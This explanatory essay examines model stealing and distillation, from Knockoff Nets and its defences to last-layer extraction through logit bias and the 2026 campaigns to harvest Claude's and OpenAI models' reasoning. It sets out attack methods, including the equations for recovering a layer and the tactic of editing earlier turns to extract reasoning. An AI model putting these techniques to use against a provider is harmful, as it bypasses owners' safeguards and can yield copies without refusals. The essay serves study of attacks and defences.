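| Bird species | 200 | 54.8% | 18.0% | 0.33 |
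| Traffic signs | 43 | 92.4% | 91.6% | 0.99 |
| Animals and vehicles | 10 | 71.1% | 53.6% | 0.75 |
| Eye disease in retina scans | 5 | 59.3% | 54.7% | 0.92 |

The two papers also disagree on general objects, the one task both tested, but by less (0.61 against 0.76 to 0.84). Their set-ups look alike, with the same architecture and ImageNet queries. However, the full-answer figures that Atli and colleagues report for this experiment don't match their main results. The bird knockoff scores 54.8% in this experiment and 70.9% in the main results, and they don't explain why. Something about the training or the number of queries must have changed, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

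Atli and colleagues argue that returning only labels hinders the attacker more when the victim has many classes, which makes sense because a label leaves out 199 of the bird classifier's 200 numbers. But the number of classes isn't the only factor, since the copy of the ten-class victim lost far more accuracy than the copy of the 43-class one. An owner with hundreds of similar classes seems to gain protection from returning only labels. However, customers then lose the probabilities too, and giving them even the second-best guess restores much of the attacker's advantage.

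### The method today

Knockoff Nets has become a standard attack for testing defenses against model stealing. Khaled, Dhaouadi and colleagues used it as one of three benchmark attacks in *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023). They note that it needs thousands of queries, while attacks that generate their own images need millions. *MISLEADER* (2025) uses it to measure how well an undefended model resists copying, and reports knockoffs that are 85.4% accurate on a task with ten classes and 53.0% on one with 100. *DeepTracer* (2025) uses it to check whether an owner can trace a stolen copy, allowing the attack from 200,000 to more than a million queries.

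Comparing such results across papers is difficult. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and found that at most 11 of them gave the attacker the same knowledge. Many papers also omit whether the copy started from a pretrained network. This is a serious omission, since the results of Zhang and colleagues show that pretraining can make the difference between 20% and 78%.

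More recently, Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, examined whether a copy that agrees with the victim overall can stand in for it in individual cases. They ran two attacks, one of them Knockoff Nets from a public software toolbox, on census records, medical images and financial text. They then made thousands of variants of each copy by randomly switching off 1% to 10% of its units, and compared the variants' decisions.

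On chest X-rays, the variants agreed with the victim about 96% of the time. No variant disagreed with the original copy on more than 4.4% of the images, but different variants disagreed on different images. At the lowest setting, 30% of the images got a different diagnosis from at least one variant, and at the highest setting 72% did. On the census tasks of predicting income and employment, the variants also differed in how unequally they treated Black and white people, even though they agreed with the victim at similar rates overall.

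The 72% counts every image on which at least one of 5,000 variants disagrees, so it can only go up as the researchers add variants. It doesn't measure how often a thief's single copy would disagree. The researchers made all the variants by adding noise to one stolen copy. Baltz and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they looked only at models close to that copy, but the noise could instead exaggerate how much two separately trained knockoffs would differ. Training several knockoffs from scratch against the same victim would show how much they differ.

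Their basic point doesn't depend on the large numbers. A copy with 96% fidelity gives a different answer from the victim on one X-ray in 25, and the overall score doesn't show which one. No one can therefore rely on the copy to predict the victim's answer for a particular patient.

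## What protecting the weights does not protect

A copy can take a company's customers even if it can't predict the original's answer to any particular query. The results in *Knockoff Nets* therefore suggest an argument about the limits of secrecy:

1. Much of a model's value lies in what it can do.
2. An outsider can approximate that ability by training on the model's answers.
3. A company that sells access to the model supplies those answers.
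4. So keeping the weights secret does not by itself keep the ability exclusive.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing how many people have access to them. Such measures guard against an intruder copying the weight file, but they don't stop a customer from training his own model on answers he has paid for.

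### What only the weights give

The first premise is close to true for a customer who only wants birds identified, and he may not need the best classifier. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes several Chinese open models as good enough for many users and free or cheap, so a copy can hurt the original's sales without matching its performance.

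Still, a stolen weight file is more useful than a knockoff. It reproduces the original on every input, including those a copier would never think to send. It also lets the thief calculate gradients, which measure how small changes to an input affect the output. Attackers who had the weights did best in the ImageNet experiment by Oh and colleagues.

Weight theft can also expose models that a company has not released. Outsiders can't query these models, so the third premise fails and they have no answers to learn from. Guarding the weights therefore protects a great deal for a company whose strongest models are still internal.

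Someone who steals the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, but someone who copies the model by training on its answers may not need to. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This is plausible, since a copy learns only from the answers in its transfer set. If those are mostly solutions to programming problems, the copy learns to program but has few examples of refusals to learn from.

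### Recovering one layer through the interface

Outsiders have also extracted some weights from commercial language models. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for less than $20.

The last layer of a language model is a matrix W with one row for each token in the vocabulary. It turns a list of h internal numbers, g, into a score for every possible next token:

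z = Wg

The model then converts the scores z into probabilities. This structure reveals the model's width, h, as in the later method of Ellis and colleagues. Carlini and colleagues also recovered the matrix. They collected the scores for many random prompts in a table Q and applied singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into simpler factors:

Q = UΣVᵀ, where UΣ = WG

G is an unknown h-by-h matrix, so the attacker gets W with its columns mixed together. Carlini and colleagues proved that no attacker can recover W exactly from the scores of a standard language model, because different weights would produce the same scores.

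No commercial service returned all the scores, but some returned probabilities for the top few tokens and let users add a bias B to the score of any token they chose. A large enough bias brings an unlikely token i into the visible list. If an unbiased token r is also on the list, the attacker can work out the difference between their original scores:

zᵢ − zᵣ = log pᵢ − log pᵣ − B

Repeating this for other tokens gives the rest of the scores, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities.

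Carlini and colleagues used the attack to find that ada has a width of 1,024 and babbage 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. On six open models, where they could check the recovered matrix against the real one, the errors were 33 to 670 times smaller than those of random weights.

But the last layer is a small part of a model. In LLaMA 65B, one of the open models Carlini and colleagues tested, it has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 262 million weights. That is 0.4% of the total, and nobody can run the model with that layer alone. They list several reasons why methods for stealing whole networks don't work on commercial language models, including the models' size, their more complicated components and the limited precision of their answers. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*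 (2026) looks one layer deeper and attributes the limit to what the outputs reveal, not to a lack of better methods.

Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about the attack, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. Such changes can help a lot. Ellis and colleagues designed a method for today's more restrictive services, but it is far more expensive and estimates the width without recovering the layer.

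### Detecting a copier's queries

The owner of a model decides which queries to answer. Atli and colleagues used this to defend image classifiers against Knockoff Nets, adding a filter that examines each image before it reaches the classifier. They trained the filter to distinguish the classifier's own training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs, using the two sets to represent queries from honest customers and thieves, respectively.

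The filter caught up to 99% of the thief's images, but only 63% for the general-object classifier, probably because that classifier's own images look so much like ImageNet's. The test also assumed that honest customers send only images like the training data. If a birdwatcher uploaded a picture of a squirrel to a bird classifier, the filter would flag it.

Even a small rate of false alarms matters when thieves are rare. Suppose a filter flags 99% of thieves' queries and 1% of honest customers' queries, and that one query in a thousand comes from a thief. Out of a million queries, the filter would flag 990 from thieves and 9,990 from honest customers, so about ten out of eleven flagged queries would come from honest customers.

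The filter also doesn't help if the thief has images like those the victim model was trained on. Atli and colleagues point out that no existing detector, including their own, applies in this case, and that the copy may also be better. Their defence therefore works best against the kind of attacker described in the original paper, who sends photographs of all sorts of things.

### Altering the answers

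Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed a different defence in *Prediction Poisoning* (2020). The defender still answers the thief's queries but changes the probabilities to mislead his training. Each answer a knockoff trains on determines the direction in which its weights move, so the defender looks for an altered answer that turns this direction as far as possible from the one the true answer would give.

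If y is the victim's true probability vector and ỹ is the altered one, the defender chooses ỹ to maximise

‖ Gᵀỹ / ‖Gᵀỹ‖ − Gᵀy / ‖Gᵀy‖ ‖²

Each row of G (unrelated to the G in the previous attack) shows how the knockoff's weights must change to raise the log probability of one class. Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions. The result is 0 if the true and altered answers push the weights in the same direction, 2 if they push at right angles and 4 if they push in opposite directions. The altered probabilities must still add up to 1 and stay within a set distance of the true ones. Since the defender can't see the knockoff's weights, he estimates G with his own network.

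For the sparrow photograph, the service might lower the probability of sparrow from 0.8 to 0.55 and raise that of junco from 0.02 to 0.27. A user who only wants the species still gets the right answer, but one who has an expert check every bird below 0.7 now sends this one unnecessarily. Allowing larger changes misleads the thief more but makes the probabilities less useful to everyone.

Orekondy and colleagues report that the defence multiplied the attacker's error rate by up to 85, with minimal impact on honest users. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so it can grow 85-fold only if it starts below 1.2%. The figure must therefore come from an easy task on which the undefended copy was almost perfect, and we can infer little from it about how well the defence works on harder tasks.

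One version of the defence never changes the top label. This protects honest customers, but a thief can ignore the probabilities and train on the labels. His copy then loses no more accuracy than it would if the service returned only labels. In tests by Atli and colleagues, that loss ranged from almost nothing to two thirds of the copy's accuracy.

### Copying language models in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training their models on answers from its model Claude without permission. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

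| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | coding, using tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, using tools |

Anthropic said it had attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. It did not publish the underlying records. It also has an interest in the matter, since the three companies are its competitors and it cites the campaigns in arguing for export controls on chips.

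These campaigns differ from the attack in *Knockoff Nets*. A language model returns generated text instead of class probabilities, so a single answer can contain a full worked solution. The copiers are companies that already build capable models, whereas the attacker in *Knockoff Nets* could be a novice with $30. Some queries had purposes other than imitation. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which provides the reward signal for reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error). Distillation was already common before *Knockoff Nets*, so the similarity doesn't show that anyone took the idea from that paper.

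Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. If that account is right, a company's newest abilities become available to copiers almost as soon as they go on sale.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, as well as the three companies above, in a joint advisory on distillation (2026). They wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness.

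Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to obtain the protected reasoning of the company's models, which a model writes out before its final answer. Johnson reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25, and stopped the operation on July 28. OpenAI attributed a core part of it to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, citing security reasons. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and reported no reply.

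### Withholding the reasoning

A model's reasoning, like a classifier's probabilities, is useful to a copier because it contains information that the final answer leaves out. According to 许 (2026), in the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, Anthropic found that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%.

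So withholding the full reasoning lowered the copy's score by 8.6 points, but the copy kept 89% of its score. The 89% doesn't measure how much of the teacher's ability the summaries passed on, because the student may already have been good at programming before it was trained on them. As with the image classifiers that started from ImageNet weights, measuring how much the student gained from the teacher requires its score before copying.

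In October, Anthropic said in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that early evidence showed distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99% less data. As 许 explains, this refers to reasoning data. Anthropic had stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation with its latest models, because such edits had given attackers repeated chances to extract the reasoning. It also added classifiers that block extraction attempts, set tighter limits on accounts that keep trying, and closed tens of thousands of accounts.

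A 99% cut in harvested reasoning may reduce what copiers can learn by less than 99%, because they can still train on final answers and summaries. The SWE-bench result suggests that summaries are useful. The estimate also depends on Anthropic's ability to recognise harvesting, so it could miss a campaign that looks like ordinary use. Atli and colleagues found the same weakness in detectors for image classifiers.

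The new measures forced some honest developers to change their software. Anthropic says the classifiers' false alarm rate is below 0.1%, but since late September it has charged for blocked requests, including those it blocks by mistake. The company also gave up meaningful revenue from distillers, who had paid to use trillions of tokens. It acknowledged that one company's defences may achieve little if distillers can switch to a less protected model.

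In November, OpenAI described its own measures in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI now checks what the model sends to outside tools for leaked reasoning, and drops the stored reasoning if someone edits an earlier message. The lower success rate is a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI tried, though a defence that does well against known attacks can still fail against a new one.

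O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it. When an AI agent works on its own for a long time, the first sign that something is going wrong often appears in its reasoning, and a developer who can't read it may not stop the agent before it does damage. Losing access to the reasoning is therefore more serious than a birdwatcher's loss of a few probabilities.

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, an approach similar to *Prediction Poisoning*. This could be riskier with a language model than with a classifier. A company can distort a classifier's probabilities without changing the top label, but a program or a legal summary has no equivalent part that is always safe to change. If the company suspects the wrong customer, that customer may get a subtly worse answer and have no way to tell.

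### How much the copying explains

The three agencies conclude from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development. Scale is good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but weaker evidence of how much their models improved, which Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* identifies as the core question.

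The advisory's dates are also inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1's release. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it could not have used them for the original R1, the model that first made the company famous.

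The agencies have a stronger case when they call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. A company that trains on the answers of another company's model avoids some of the expense of working out how to produce them. But it still needs a capable model to train and the computing power to train it. Anthropic writes that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.
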